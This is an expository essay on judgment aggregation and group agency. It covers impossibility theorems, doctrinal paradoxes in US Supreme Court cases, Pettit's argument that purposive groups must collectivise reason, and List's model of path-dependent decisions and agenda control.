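A group might accept an occasional contradiction if this let it decide each question separately without giving all the power to a few members. In *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, Nehama (2018) studied rules for deciding p, q and "p and q" that are consistent for all but a small share of profiles and almost satisfy independence. If the share is small enough, such a rule must almost always reject one of the premises or almost always agree with an oligarchy, in which a fixed subgroup decides by unanimity.

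In Nehama's theorem, the permitted share of failures shrinks with the square of the number of members, so for a group of 100 it is a hundredth of what it is for a group of ten. This left open whether a large group could find a fair rule that fails only very rarely. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) settled the question by proving that a rule which treats each proposition separately and in the same way, and which almost always respects "and", must be close to an oligarchy or to a rule that ignores the votes. How close depends on how often the rule fails but not on the number of members.

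Suppose a group of 101 people accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of its members vote for it, and otherwise accepts its negation. If members' opinions are random, propositions p and q each get about half the votes and almost never reach the threshold. The group is almost always consistent, but only because it rejects nearly every proposition.

Both theorems assume that all consistent opinions are equally likely, which Nehama calls "certainly unrealistic". If members usually accept both premises, as in the 60 per cent case, majority voting in a large group is almost always consistent and gives everyone equal power. Tolerating rare failures can therefore help a group that knows its members tend to agree, but not one that wants a rule to work well across the whole range of possible opinions.

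### Evidence from courts

The best field evidence comes from the US Supreme Court, whose justices publish their reasons as well as their votes. *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949) concerned a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue citizens of other states in federal court. Three justices upheld the law because they thought Congress had the power to pass it under one part of the Constitution. Two others rejected that argument but thought the District counted as a state under another part. So five of the nine justices upheld the law, although a majority rejected each ground. The case has the same structure as the retrial example.

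*Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) presents *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991) as another real instance of the problem. Five justices found that a murder defendant's confession was involuntary, and five found that using it at his trial had not been harmless. Together these findings required a new trial, but only four justices held both. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was voluntary, but he accepted the majority's finding that it was not and voted for a new trial. His vote made the Court's judgement consistent with its findings, although his own views implied a different result.

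*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a count by Matthew Hitt, who found 146 dilemmas in the Supreme Court's decisions from 1946 to 2010, or slightly more than two a year. The Court decided very roughly a hundred cases a year in that period, so about one case in fifty was a dilemma. This figure is only a rough guide. Hitt looked only at cases in which no single opinion had majority support, and a newer search found 11 dilemmas he had not listed, some from after 2010. But the paper also counts cases as dilemmas if some justices were silent about a reason and no reason won a majority, which makes the judgements incomplete but not contradictory. The Supreme Court also hears unusually difficult cases, so lower courts may meet the problem less often.

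Even a rare dilemma can matter if later courts have to follow the decision. After *Tidewater*, some courts followed the justices' votes on the legal issues and others followed the outcome. The paper also tests how later courts treated 14 decisions in which a majority agreed on an intermediate reason but not on the grounds for it. A language model classified each later citation as positive, negative or neutral. Judges cited the majority's reason more favourably than the leading opinion's grounds for it in nine cases, less favourably in three and equally in two, though the typical gap was small. These results suggest that judges give somewhat less weight to grounds that lacked majority support, but 14 cases are too few to establish how courts generally respond.

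No comparable measurement appears to exist for companies or public bodies. Gieske and colleagues noted that suitable real-world data were not readily available, and *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) says it is unclear whether the problem is a significant concern in practice. Measuring how often it occurs would require members' judgements on each reason as well as on the final decision, but many organisations record only the decision.

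### How people vote and what discussion changes

A group's procedure can resolve a conflict or hide it. If a board votes only on its final decision, nobody may notice that the majority views on the underlying reasons support the opposite decision. How often groups notice a dilemma therefore depends partly on the procedure they choose.

The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon gave participants sets of judgements that produced a doctrinal paradox and asked whether the group should vote on each premise or only on the conclusion. In one example, a panel had to decide whether someone was both young and trilingual. Participants generally leaned towards a single vote on the conclusion, partly because they found it simpler. Support for voting on each premise ranged from 35 to 52 per cent, depending on the condition. In later experiments, changing whether the same judgements were described positively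 or negatively reversed many participants' preferences, and with them the group's verdict. People do not seem to have a settled view of which procedure is right, so an institution that lets members choose one case by case may decide similar cases differently.

*Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which participants considered groups that disagreed about conflicting arguments, for example over whether a car park was bright enough for a witness to recognise a suspect. The experiments compared two principles. Under the first, the group adopts the position with the most votes. Under the second, it never accepts or rejects an argument against any member's view, even if this leaves the question open. Participants generally preferred the first principle, though not in every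 condition. This suggests that many people would find it hard to accept a rule that avoids contradictions by letting a few members block a decision.

Discussion might prevent the problem by bringing members' views into unidimensional alignment. The main evidence comes from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answer questions before and after discussing an issue. List and the political scientists Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean found that discussion brought people's rankings of policies closer to a pattern that rules out circular majorities, especially on issues that had received little public attention. But this evidence concerns preferences, and people who come to rank policies along a common dimension may still disagree about the reasons for them. List also cautions that the effect depends on how much members initially disagree.

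Discussion can also make members better informed without making the group's judgements consistent. If discussion in a large group judging two true premises raised each member's reliability from 55 to 65 per cent, the group's judgements would still almost certainly be inconsistent, provided the members' errors remained independent. To prevent this, discussion would have to raise their reliability above 71 per cent, or make those who are right about one premise more likely to be right about the other.

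## Why groups with a purpose are pressed to reason as one

The figures on how often groups contradict themselves mostly concern groups that vote on connected questions together. Many groups avoid this by voting on what to do without voting on their reasons. Pettit accepts that this protects a group on any one occasion but denies that the protection lasts. A group's decisions go on record whatever its members' reasons were, and eventually it will face a question that its earlier decisions already settle. It can then vote afresh and risk contradicting itself, or it can treat the answer as settled. In 2003 he argued from this that groups with a purpose have to collectivise reason.

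### The nine steps

The argument concerns purposive groups, whose members coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. Examples include museums, states, trade unions, companies, juries, research teams and friends planning a holiday, but not pedestrians on a street, people who share an accent or people who chat on the same internet forum. For simplicity, Pettit first supposes that all the members have an equal vote.

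Steps 1 to 4 explain why such a group will meet discursive dilemmas:

1. People who pursue a common purpose have to make judgements about how to act, such as what opportunities they have and which means are best.
2. Unlike a tug-of-war team, they usually have to discuss these judgements explicitly, so the group builds up a record of judgements.
3. The record constrains later judgements. In some new cases, only one answer will fit what the group has already accepted.
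4. At some point, the group will therefore have to choose between following its members' votes and keeping its judgements consistent.

Steps 5 to 7 explain why the group will choose consistency:

5. A group that tolerates inconsistency over time is neither effective nor credible. Actions based on conflicting judgements cannot all advance one purpose, and nobody can plausibly present them as doing so.
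6. Every purposive group needs to promote its purpose effectively and to be able to show that it does. Otherwise it will lose its hold on its members or the respect of outsiders.
7. Every purposive group is therefore bound to try to collectivise reason.

Steps 8 and 9 concern the method, and the main conclusion does not depend on them:

8. If a group always restored consistency by giving up an earlier judgement, nobody could take it seriously.
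9. It must therefore often let its earlier judgements decide new questions.

List and Pettit's theorem matters most at step 4, because it shows that no fair rule can follow members' votes question by question and still guarantee consistent results. If such a rule existed, a group could adopt it and would never have to choose between following the votes and being consistent. The other steps are claims about what groups need, which examples of real groups can support or undermine.

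### A party's three votes

Pettit illustrates the argument with a political party that settles its policies by majority vote. In March it announces that it will not raise taxes if it wins office. In June it announces that it will spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more in other areas as well. With three members, the votes might be:

| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more in other areas? |
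|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | no |
| Member B | no | no | yes |
| Member C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | yes | yes |

If the party does not borrow, each member has a workable budget. A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would pay for other spending by cutting defence, and C would raise taxes to pay for both. But the majority positions would commit the party to increasing both kinds of spending without raising taxes to pay for them.

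The party has three courses open to it:

- It can let all three votes stand and live with the contradiction.
- It can let the decisions of March and June settle the question in September. Other spending then cannot rise, although B and C want it to.
- It can accept the September vote and go back on an earlier decision. It would have to raise taxes against the wishes of A and B, or cancel the defence increase against the wishes of A and C.

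Pettit thinks the party would become a laughing stock among its followers and the electorate if it let the contradiction stand. It could occasionally reverse an earlier decision, but doing so often would also make it a laughing stock. So in most cases it will follow its earlier decisions.

Each of the three consistent budgets matches one member's views, and adopting it would overrule the other two members on one question. Consistency gives the party no reason to prefer cutting public services to cutting the army or raising taxes. If the party sticks to its earlier votes, it will adopt A's budget, but only because it voted on taxes and defence first.

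A real party would probably look for another way out, such as borrowing or forecasting that economic growth will bring in more revenue. Either would mean revising the example's unstated assumption that present taxes must cover all spending. Groups can often find such an assumption to revise, so a record seldom constrains a new decision as tightly as step 3 suggests. But the new assumption goes on record too, so a party that has forecast growth in one budget has to plan for it in the next.

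### Where the pressure comes from

Steps 5 and 6 combine three sources of pressure: failed action, the loss of members' trust and the loss of outsiders' respect. These pressures affect different groups and do not always favour consistency.

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit say that an agent breaks down when it acts on inconsistent judgements, because those judgements support actions that nobody can carry out. If the party won office, its finance minister would have to write a single budget, and no budget could do everything the party had decided, whether or not any voter had noticed the contradiction. But this happens only when the group has to act on the conflicting judgements together, so a party in opposition, which has no budget to write, would avoid the problem.

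Members' trust matters because people join a party and campaign for it because of what they think it stands for, and they cannot tell what they are supporting if its policies conflict. But members also expect the party to listen to them. The workers who vote on each premise must accept a pay sacrifice they all oppose, and they might lose faith in their group because it was consistent. In step 6, Pettit includes only the loss of trust caused by contradiction. Members' trust supports his conclusion in groups whose members mind contradictions more than being overruled, and it is not obvious that most groups are like this.

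Outsiders' respect matters most to groups that need others to believe them. Pettit contrasts a political party with the public. An opinion poll may show majorities for lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Nobody can fairly criticise the public for this, since each person polled may have a consistent view. But voters can criticise a party that adopts the same three positions, because a party is supposed to check that its positions are consistent.

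Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, explains why outsiders can hold a group to its word even more strictly than a person. A person who fails to act on a stated intention can say they misread their own mind, but a group cannot say this when its authorised spokesperson has announced the intention, because the announcement is what gives the group that intention. The group can still say it changed its mind, unless it has pledged not to. Companies that want credit or long contracts have good reason to make such pledges, and each pledge gives outsiders another statement to hold them to.

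It is still unclear in what sense a group is "bound" to respond to these pressures. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, distinguishes a social scientist's prediction from a practical necessity that people face because of their aims. He favours the practical reading because Pettit offers no developed theory for predicting how groups behave. On this reading, a party that contradicts itself for years is no counterexample, just as someone who wants to be in Paris by noon has to catch the early train even if they in fact miss it. But this also means that we cannot learn from the argument how consistent institutions actually are. Roth thinks that the practical reading also leaves Pettit to explain why it makes sense for individuals to take part, for example why B and C should go along with the party if it adopts A's budget.

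### Consistency without agreement

B and C can go along with the budget without changing their minds about it. Suppose the party has a standing rule that earlier policies bind later ones. In September the chair applies the rule and announces that other spending will not rise. B and C still think that it should, but the party's positions are now consistent and will stay so as long as members follow the rule. The rule requires members to act in certain ways, such as campaigning on the agreed programme, but leaves them free to believe what they like.

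The party's members therefore do not need to be unidimensionally aligned, and Pettit's argument gives no reason to expect members of a lasting institution to come to share its views.

Most members of large organisations do not vote on what the organisation should do. Pettit holds that people can endorse a procedure either by voting for it or by choosing not to leave or object when everyone knows that they could. No group can vote on all its procedures, because each vote would need a procedure, which would need another vote, and so on without end. Every group therefore follows some procedures because that is how its members do things. An organisation can rely on voting far less, leaving most decisions to committees and officers while the other members merely put up with the results.

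Pettit (2023) calls this acquiescence, which he says must be intentional but need not be voluntary. Unlike bees, which keep a hive going mechanically, employees know that they are contributing to what their company does, even if they took the job only because the alternative was starvation. This partly answers Roth by showing that people can have good reasons to play a part in a group whose decisions they reject. But someone who works only for the wages has little reason to care whether the company's judgements are consistent. In a large organisation, the pressure towards consistency probably falls mainly on the directors, lawyers and officials who have to make its decisions work or defend them in public.

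### How much inconsistency a group can tolerate

Pettit says that groups are under enormous pressure to collectivise reason "short of resorting to deception", but he allows that they may sometimes choose to live with an inconsistency, openly or in secret. He finds it hard to imagine a group that generally does this and is still effective or credible. A counterexample to his argument would therefore have to be a group that routinely contradicts itself and still does its work well, since he already accepts occasional contradictions.

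Large organisations may come close to this by keeping issues apart. Suppose a town council's housing department plans for a growing population while its education department plans for a shrinking one. Both plans can run for years, because no single decision relies on both forecasts. The town may end up with new estates and too few schools, which would be a serious failure, but the council would keep functioning. The contradiction would become hard to ignore only if something such as a shared budget brought the two forecasts together. Pettit assumes that groups will not refuse to draw out the implications of their views. This is reasonable for a court or a small committee, but much less so for an organisation with dozens of departments, which also has by far the most judgements on record.

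A group can also avoid conflicts between its judgements by keeping them vague. If the party had promised in March only to keep taxes fair, its later decisions would not have conflicted with the promise. Vague judgements weaken step 3 because they rule out very little. They do not remove the constraint altogether, since step 3 also covers judgements that are logically consistent but fail to cohere in some looser sense. Vagueness also makes judgements harder to act on, because officials cannot collect a fair tax until somebody decides who pays how much. Groups can therefore stay vague mainly about things they never have to act on, and the general values in a mission statement are likely to come under less pressure than the rules that staff apply every day.

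A group can protect its reputation by deception for as long as the deception works. The party could promise low taxes to business leaders and higher spending to trade unions, and hope that neither found out what the other had been told. But the finance minister would still need a budget that adds up. So the possibility of deception weakens the case for consistent announcements more than the case for consistent plans.

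Groups that exist only briefly may escape the pressure to reason as one. Pettit applies his argument to juries and to friends planning a holiday, but the friends will make few judgements before they go home, and nobody will mind much if these are inconsistent. The argument is most convincing for groups that last, act often on connected judgements and have to explain themselves.

### Whether group agents have to be rational

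*Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, the economist Robert Sugden's (2012) review of List and Pettit's book, challenges the more basic assumption that a group has to meet standards of rationality to be an agent at all. One reason for doubting this assumption is that people are agents even though their beliefs often conflict. Someone may believe that they always finish work late and also believe, every Monday, that this week's work will be done by Friday, yet still hold down a job. It is therefore not obvious that a committee's beliefs must be consistent for it to act.

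The example of inconsistent people does not refute List and Pettit, because they do not require perfect rationality. Pettit holds that agents generally do better by meeting standards of rationality, and in 2003 he required a group to meet them only within feasible limits and under favourable conditions. But if an agent can be somewhat inconsistent, how rational a group must be is a matter of degree, and Pettit does not say how much inconsistency is too much.

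*Five elements of group agency* suggests a better answer. Pettit objects there that majority voting can lock a group into inconsistent judgements and leave it unable to respond when these cause trouble or attract criticism. A person who notices that two of their beliefs conflict can give one up, but a group that always adopts the majority view can do this only if some members change their votes, and members who are each consistent may see no reason to. On this view, an agent needs a way to correct contradictions when they matter. This requirement is easier to defend than a demand for consistency, and it fits the fact that people and institutions get by with many contradictions they have never had to face.

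### From binding records to straw votes

Pettit's account of how groups should correct contradictions also changed. In 2003 he expected them usually to let earlier judgements decide later ones. By 2007, as Townsend recounts in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013), he thought a rule that always did this was too rigid. Someone who finds that their beliefs imply something incredible may do better to give up one of those beliefs than to accept the implication. A group bound by its earlier judgements would be consistent, but it could not learn that one of them was wrong.

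Pettit's alternative is the straw vote, which does not bind the group until it has checked the result. His 2023 paper sets out the procedure as follows:

1. Members vote on each issue as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it provisionally.
4. If it is not, they find the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They restore consistency by rejecting one or more of these votes.

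A group can delegate the check to a committee, or even let the committee decide what to give up. It can also have a committee work out which combinations of judgements are consistent and then let all the members choose among them.

With this procedure, the party would discover its problem in September, but it might not solve it. Members would have to choose which of their three decisions to give up. If each held to their own budget, A would give up the increase in other spending, B the increase in defence spending and C the promise on taxes, so no proposal would have a majority. Pettit accepts that members may fail to resolve a conflict, and says that they then fail as a group agent and might have to dissolve. A party with an election to fight would be more likely to bargain or let its leader decide.

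The 2023 paper also makes a different claim about which groups have to be consistent. In 2003 Pettit argued that any purposive group comes under pressure to collectivise reason. In 2023 he argues that a group must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances to count as an agent. Strangers who form a human chain to save a child from drowning act together, but they are not a group agent, because nothing about how they are organised settles what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff. A lasting but chaotic organisation could be evidence against the 2003 argument, but it is weak evidence against the 2023 account, because one can reply that the organisation is not a group agent. The later claim is therefore harder to refute, but it gives less reason to expect any particular organisation to be consistent.

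### Who responds to the pressure

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born". Townsend asks who makes them. If the members are only a collection of individuals, no group seems to exist yet that could start reasoning as one. If they can already reason as one, they have no need to start.

He introduces the puzzle with a television station that wants to show Olympic diving in place of one of two programmes. It asks three viewers, who do not know one another, what they would like:

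| | Show diving instead of one of them? | Drop *Game of Thrones*? | Drop *Mad Men*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | yes | no | yes |
| Viewer B | yes | yes | no |
| Viewer C | no | no | no |
| Majority | yes | no | no |

The answers have the same structure as the votes in the retrial case, but the viewers face no dilemma. Each majority is a different pair of viewers, so the viewers disagree with each other but none of them contradicts themselves. Townsend asks why the same is not true of a court. Critics who call the court's verdicts irrational seem to assume that the court is already a single agent. If they do, the dilemma cannot explain how it became one.

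He finds a good answer in the idea of purpose. If the three viewers bought the station, they would have to settle its schedule, and the same answers would cause them a problem. They could share this purpose without being a group agent, because a joint intention consists only of individual attitudes. Each intends that they run the station together and intends to do their part. They intend this because they believe the others have similar intentions, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Each owner then has a reason of their own to prevent contradictions that would stop them from running the station. Townsend therefore accepts that Pettit can explain the pressure without assuming a group agent.

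Townsend objects to the response, collectivising reason, because it requires members to be willing to speak and act for judgements that they reject. He thinks that they then serve as parts of the group's machinery instead of acting as agents, and that people cannot intend to take part in something in this way. He compares them to someone who wants to discover purely by accident that their partner is having an affair. They can wish for this but cannot intend it, because a discovery they tried to bring about would not be an accident.

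This comparison is unconvincing because planning to be consistent, unlike planning an accident, is not self-defeating. A worker who votes against a pay sacrifice, loses the vote and then makes the sacrifice is still acting as an agent, and may have had good reasons for agreeing to the voting rule. Pettit's later account of acquiescence describes people in this position.

Townsend also considers whether members could set up a procedure together and leave it to produce consistent judgements. He thinks this fails for straw votes, because they require the group to examine and revise its own judgements. According to Pettit, when an individual reasons, the person does the reasoning, not some part of the person's brain. By analogy, the group itself would have to do the reasoning in a straw vote, so it would already have to be an agent. This is a more serious objection, but the analogy has a weak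 point. Unlike brain cells, the members of a group can notice a contradiction, discuss it and want to resolve it because of their shared purpose. They could do this as individuals at first and gradually become a group agent as the practice became established. Townsend allows that abilities can develop in a similar way, as when people become trustworthy because others trust them.

O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, finds a related difficulty in procedures that put some questions first. A group needs a reason for the order it chooses, but an argument for an order has several connected premises, and the group must then decide in what order to consider those. The same regress arises if a group leaves technical questions to its experts, since non-experts are bad at recognising who the experts are. The group could stop the regress by drawing lots or following tradition, but then it would not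 have reasoned its way to its procedure. O'Madagain concedes that individuals have to start somewhere too, and Pettit had already argued that every group follows some procedures without voting on them. A group can therefore still be consistent once it has a procedure, but luck, habit or an outside authority will have helped to shape its later judgements.

Townsend tentatively proposes that other people help to make a group an agent by recognising it as one. He takes the idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel. People cannot become good chess players just by regarding themselves as good; players whom they regard as good must also recognise them as good. In the same way, members who jointly present themselves as a single agent become one if the community whose recognition they seek treats them as one.

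This claim suits states and companies, which can do little unless other states, courts and creditors deal with them. It is less plausible for three partners who secretly run an investment fund, because their plans have to fit together whether or not anyone else knows the fund exists. Recognition does not make anyone's votes consistent, but it can make inconsistency more damaging. The viewers could give the station conflicting answers without embarrassment because nobody treated them as one agent. Once voters treat a party as a single agent, they expect it to explain why the policy it announced in September does not fit the ones it announced in March and June.

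## How the order of decisions fixes what a group is committed to

The party that sticks to its earlier votes ends up with member A's budget only because it voted on taxes and defence first. List (2004) studied such cases in general in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*. He calls a series of decisions path-dependent if its outcome depends on the order of the questions.

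### Following the record

List's groups take their questions one at a time, under a rule he calls "priority-to-the-past":

1. The group checks whether the judgements it has already accepted settle the new question.
2. If they do, it accepts what follows from them, whatever its members think about the question.
3. If they do not, it votes, and the majority decides.

A group that does this never contradicts itself, because it never accepts anything that conflicts with its earlier decisions. List thinks the rule is most plausible where the law requires a body to follow precedent, or where going back on a decision would cost too much or damage the group's credibility. A group can also order its decisions by importance instead of time. A court follows the rule in this sense when it rules on the contract and the breach before it turns to liability.

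On the hospital board, one majority accepts a duty of care (p), another accepts that the duty would require the hospital to fund health cover (p → q), and a third opposes funding it (q). None of these views settles another question by itself, but any two of them settle the third. The board therefore follows its majority on two questions and has to infer the answer to the last:

| Last question | What the board has already accepted | What it must conclude | Members it overrules | Whose judgement set it adopts |
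|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must we fund the cover? (q) | There is a duty, and a duty would require cover | We must fund the cover | 2 and 3 | Member 1's |
| Would a duty require cover? (p → q) | There is a duty, and we need not fund cover | The duty does not require cover | 1 and 3 | Member 2's |
| Is there a duty? (p) | A duty would require cover, and we need not fund it | There is no duty | 1 and 2 | Member 3's |

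Swapping the first two questions makes no difference, so the six possible orders lead to three outcomes. In each case, the board adopts the entire judgement set of the one member who disagrees with the other members on the last question.

### Commitments that no member holds

The outcome does not always match somebody's views. List adapts an example of Pettit's in which three members of a government agree that they can increase spending on two of education, health care and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three. Their views are:

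| | More for education? | More for health care? | More for defence? | Raise taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the government rules out a tax rise in January, then approves more money for education in February and for health care in March. In April it has to refuse more money for defence, and it ends up with A's programme. If it decides the three spending questions first, it approves all of them and then has to raise taxes, although every member opposes a tax rise. Taxes come last in six of the 24 possible orders, and in those six the government is committed to a programme that none of its members holds and that it never considered as a whole.

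Changes of membership can have the same effect. Suppose the hospital board accepts that it has the duty and that the duty requires funding the cover, and then all its members retire. Their successors inherit both judgements, so the rule would commit the board to funding the cover even if every new member opposed it.

The rule protects whatever the majority happened to accept first, so it does not inherently favour generous policies over frugal ones. Depending on the order, the same three people with the same opinions can end up funding the cover or denying that they owe the workers anything. A bias could still arise from a group's habits if it usually took one kind of question before another. A board that adopts its principles before it looks at the cost will sometimes have to pay for things that most of its members would have refused, while a board that fixes its budget first will sometimes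 have to weaken its principles.

### When the order matters

List proves that one order of decisions will lead a group to accept a proposition, and another will lead it to accept the negation, if and only if one consistent set of majority views implies the proposition and another consistent set implies its negation. These are the majority's views on each question, ignoring what the group has already decided.

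If the group first considers the views that imply the proposition, it accepts them all, because they are consistent with one another, and the proposition follows. If it starts with the views that imply the negation, it accepts the negation instead. Conversely, a group that follows the rule accepts something only if it is the majority's view or follows from majority views already on record, so without both sets of views, no two orders could lead to opposite answers. On the hospital board, the majority views on the duty and on what it requires together imply that the board must fund the cover, while the majority's direct view is that it need not.

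Two such sets exist if and only if the majority views are inconsistent as a whole, so this kind of path dependence is exactly as common as the discursive dilemma.

List then uses his 2002 theorem with Pettit to show that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Under any anonymous and systematic rule that accepts every profile, the process will, for some profiles, either leave a question open or give a result that depends on the order. The familiar ways to avoid order dependence are to have members whose views line up, let one member dictate the results, or leave some questions unanswered.

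A milder form of path dependence can occur even if the group's views are consistent. In the earlier group of ten, which accepts a proposition only with more than two thirds of the votes, seven members accept p, seven accept q, and four accept both. If the group takes p and q first, it accepts each and must then accept "p and q". If it starts with "p and q", there are four votes in favour and six against, so it leaves the question open. The two results do not contradict each other, but only the first order commits the group to the conjunction. Requiring a large enough supermajority therefore prevents reversals, but the order can still affect what the group accepts, whereas requiring unanimity makes the order irrelevant.

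Individuals can be path-dependent as well. List imagines someone who finds all of these claims plausible when he considers them separately:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- National service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.

If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable and later has to deny that young people should be free to choose. Both arguments are valid and start from claims he was inclined to accept.

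A more careful thinker would notice that some judgements conflict and give one up before going further. This is harder for a group that only counts votes.

### Controlling the order

Whoever sets the order of a path-dependent process can influence the result without changing anyone's mind. In List's example, someone who wants more money for defence should have the government vote on taxes last, and someone who opposes it should have the vote on defence last. Postponing a vote can defeat the majority. If the chair of the hospital board wants to fund the cover but proposes it at the start, two of the three members would vote it down. The chair should instead ask the board to affirm its duty of care and then ask what that duty requires.

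To use this power, the chair must know roughly how members will vote and how the questions are connected. If the majority views are consistent and cover every question, no order will change the result. When the majority views conflict, the chair can choose only among the outcomes they allow. The hospital board has four consistent judgement sets, but no order will lead it to the one that none of its members holds, which is to deny the duty and fund the cover anyway.

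Often nobody sets the order. A court hears cases as litigants bring them, and a board deals with an accident when it happens. This prevents a chair from manipulating the result by choosing the order, but it leaves the result to chance. If a hospital denies that it has a duty, chance is hardly a better reason for the denial than manipulation.

Even when a group fixes the order in advance, its members may have an incentive to misrepresent their views. Suppose the government has to decide whether to increase taxes, education, health care and defence spending, in that order, and member C cares most about defence. C also wants more money for health care, but approving it would rule out the defence increase. If C votes against the health care increase, it fails by two votes to one, and the defence increase then passes. List proves that nobody has an incentive to misrepresent their views in this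 way if every order would give the same outcome, provided that an extra vote for a proposition never counts against it. So even a group that never changes its order has reason to care whether a different one would change the outcome.

### Precedent in courts

Kornhauser's *Modeling collegial courts I* (1992) had already examined path dependence in courts with several judges, and List suggests that deciding by precedent might be a form of priority to the past. Lawyers call a court's practice of respecting its own earlier decisions horizontal stare decisis, to distinguish it from following a higher court. Cameron, Kornhauser and Parameswaran (2019) note that appeal courts in most legal systems draw each panel from a larger bench, so a panel may have to respect a decision in which none of its members took part.

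Real courts are less strict than List's rule. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court kept the central holding of its abortion decision in *Roe v. Wade*, although some justices had reservations about whether *Roe* was correct. FindLaw's *How Should the Supreme Court Weigh Its Own Precedent?* explains that the Court wanted a special reason for overruling a case, beyond the belief that it was wrong, but did not regard precedent as an "inexorable command". Precedent therefore counts strongly against overruling a case but can be outweighed, and in 2022 a later majority overruled both decisions for reasons it considered strong enough.

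Individual justices also seem to feel less bound by precedent than the doctrine suggests. The political scientists Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal found that Supreme Court justices who dissented from a landmark decision generally did not come to support it in later cases. A court can still follow a precedent its dissenters reject, as long as enough of the other judges accept it. But if few judges ever vote against their own views for the sake of precedent, past decisions will constrain the court mainly while its membership stays much the same.

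Lindquist and Cross (2005) set out to measure how far judges lose discretion as precedents accumulate, drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of judges to authors who take turns adding chapters to a single novel. Research of this kind can test whether earlier decisions bind later judges, as List's model assumes. It is much harder to test whether a different order of decisions would have produced different law, because no court decides the same questions twice with the same judges and no memory of the first time. An experiment could come closer by giving many groups the same case files and varying only the order of the questions.

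### Taking a straw vote

Pettit's straw vote, in which results stay provisional until members have checked them, is meant to stop the order of a group's decisions from fixing what it is committed to. The hospital board would vote on all three questions, find that the results conflict, and then choose which result to give up. A board that strictly follows its earlier decisions never needs to vote on the last question, so it may not find out that it has overruled a majority.

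Knowing about the conflict does not resolve it. Suppose the members rank the three consistent outcomes that have some support as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | fund the cover | accept the duty without cover | deny the duty |
| Member 2 | accept the duty without cover | deny the duty | fund the cover |
| Member 3 | deny the duty | fund the cover | accept the duty without cover |

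Member 3's ranking is plausible, because someone who thinks a duty of care would require health cover could well regard admitting the duty and then refusing the cover as the worst option. The members' rankings form a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to another by two votes to one. If the board votes between two options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. The chair can therefore control the outcome again, this time by putting the preferred option last.

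To escape this, at least one member has to reconsider a judgement or agree to let the board hold a position that the member rejects, which takes discussion. Members also have to accept that a vote they won in March may be reopened in September.

Checking also takes time, and it takes longer as the record grows. Three judgements can conflict even if any two of them are compatible, so the group has to compare a new judgement with pairs of old ones as well as with each old one. If a group has 50 judgements on record, a new one could conflict with any of 1,225 pairs. Most of these pairs will have nothing to do with the new question, but somebody has to know the record well enough to find the ones that do.

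Other people may also have relied on an earlier decision. If the hospital has told the contract workers that it accepts a duty of care, and some of them have turned down other jobs because of this, withdrawing the judgement affects those workers as well as the board's records. The straw vote is therefore most useful when connected questions come up together and nobody has acted on the answers. When the questions come up years apart, List's reasons for following the record count against reopening it.

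A group could instead always follow its latest vote and revise earlier judgements to fit. List mentions this as a "priority-to-the-present" rule. The order of decisions would still matter, because the last decision would stand rather than the early ones.

### Learning something new

A group's judgements can also depend on whether it votes before or after it learns something. Suppose the hospital board decided last what the duty requires, and so accepts the duty but denies that it requires funding health cover. A court then rules that the hospital has a duty of care. If the board adds the ruling to its record, nothing changes, because it had already accepted the duty. But if the members first revise their own views and then vote again, Member 3, who had denied the duty but agreed that it would require cover, may now favour funding. If so, the board funds the cover by two votes to one, because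 Member 1 already favours it.

Dietrich and List (2024), in *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, call an aggregation rule dynamically rational if the group reaches the same judgements whether its members revise their views before the group combines them or the group revises its collective judgements afterwards. They prove that if the propositions on the agenda are connected in more than trivial ways, no rule with the standard properties is dynamically rational under any method of revision that meets some basic conditions. One way to avoid this result is to use the premise-based procedure, which is dynamically rational if revision also works through the premises.

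Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, obtained a positive result for groups whose members have degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no judgements. It has four conditions:

- The members already agree on the probability of every proposition in a "common ground", and none of these probabilities is zero. If two propositions belong to the common ground, so does their conjunction.
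- Everything the group learns comes from the common ground.
- Members update by Bayesian conditioning, so that after learning a, a member's new probability for b is the old probability of "a and b" divided by the old probability of a.
- The group's probability for each proposition is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with fixed weights.

Under these conditions, the group gets the same result whether it averages first or updates first. The members also still agree about the common ground afterwards, so they can learn something else from it. Gordienko and colleagues also show that, on most agendas, averaging is the only kind of rule that treats each proposition separately and respects any certainty that the members could share. This makes the restriction to averages less arbitrary.

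In their example, three people consider whether an ageing population is straining health care and pensions (a) and whether the country needs new immigration policies to attract skilled workers (b). All three assign a probability of 0.7 to a, but their probabilities for "a and b" are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. After learning that a is true, they assign b probabilities of about 0.86, 0.71 and 0.43, which average 0.67. If they instead average before learning a, the probability of "a and b" is about 0.47, and dividing this by 0.7 also gives 0.67. The results match because everyone divides by the same number.

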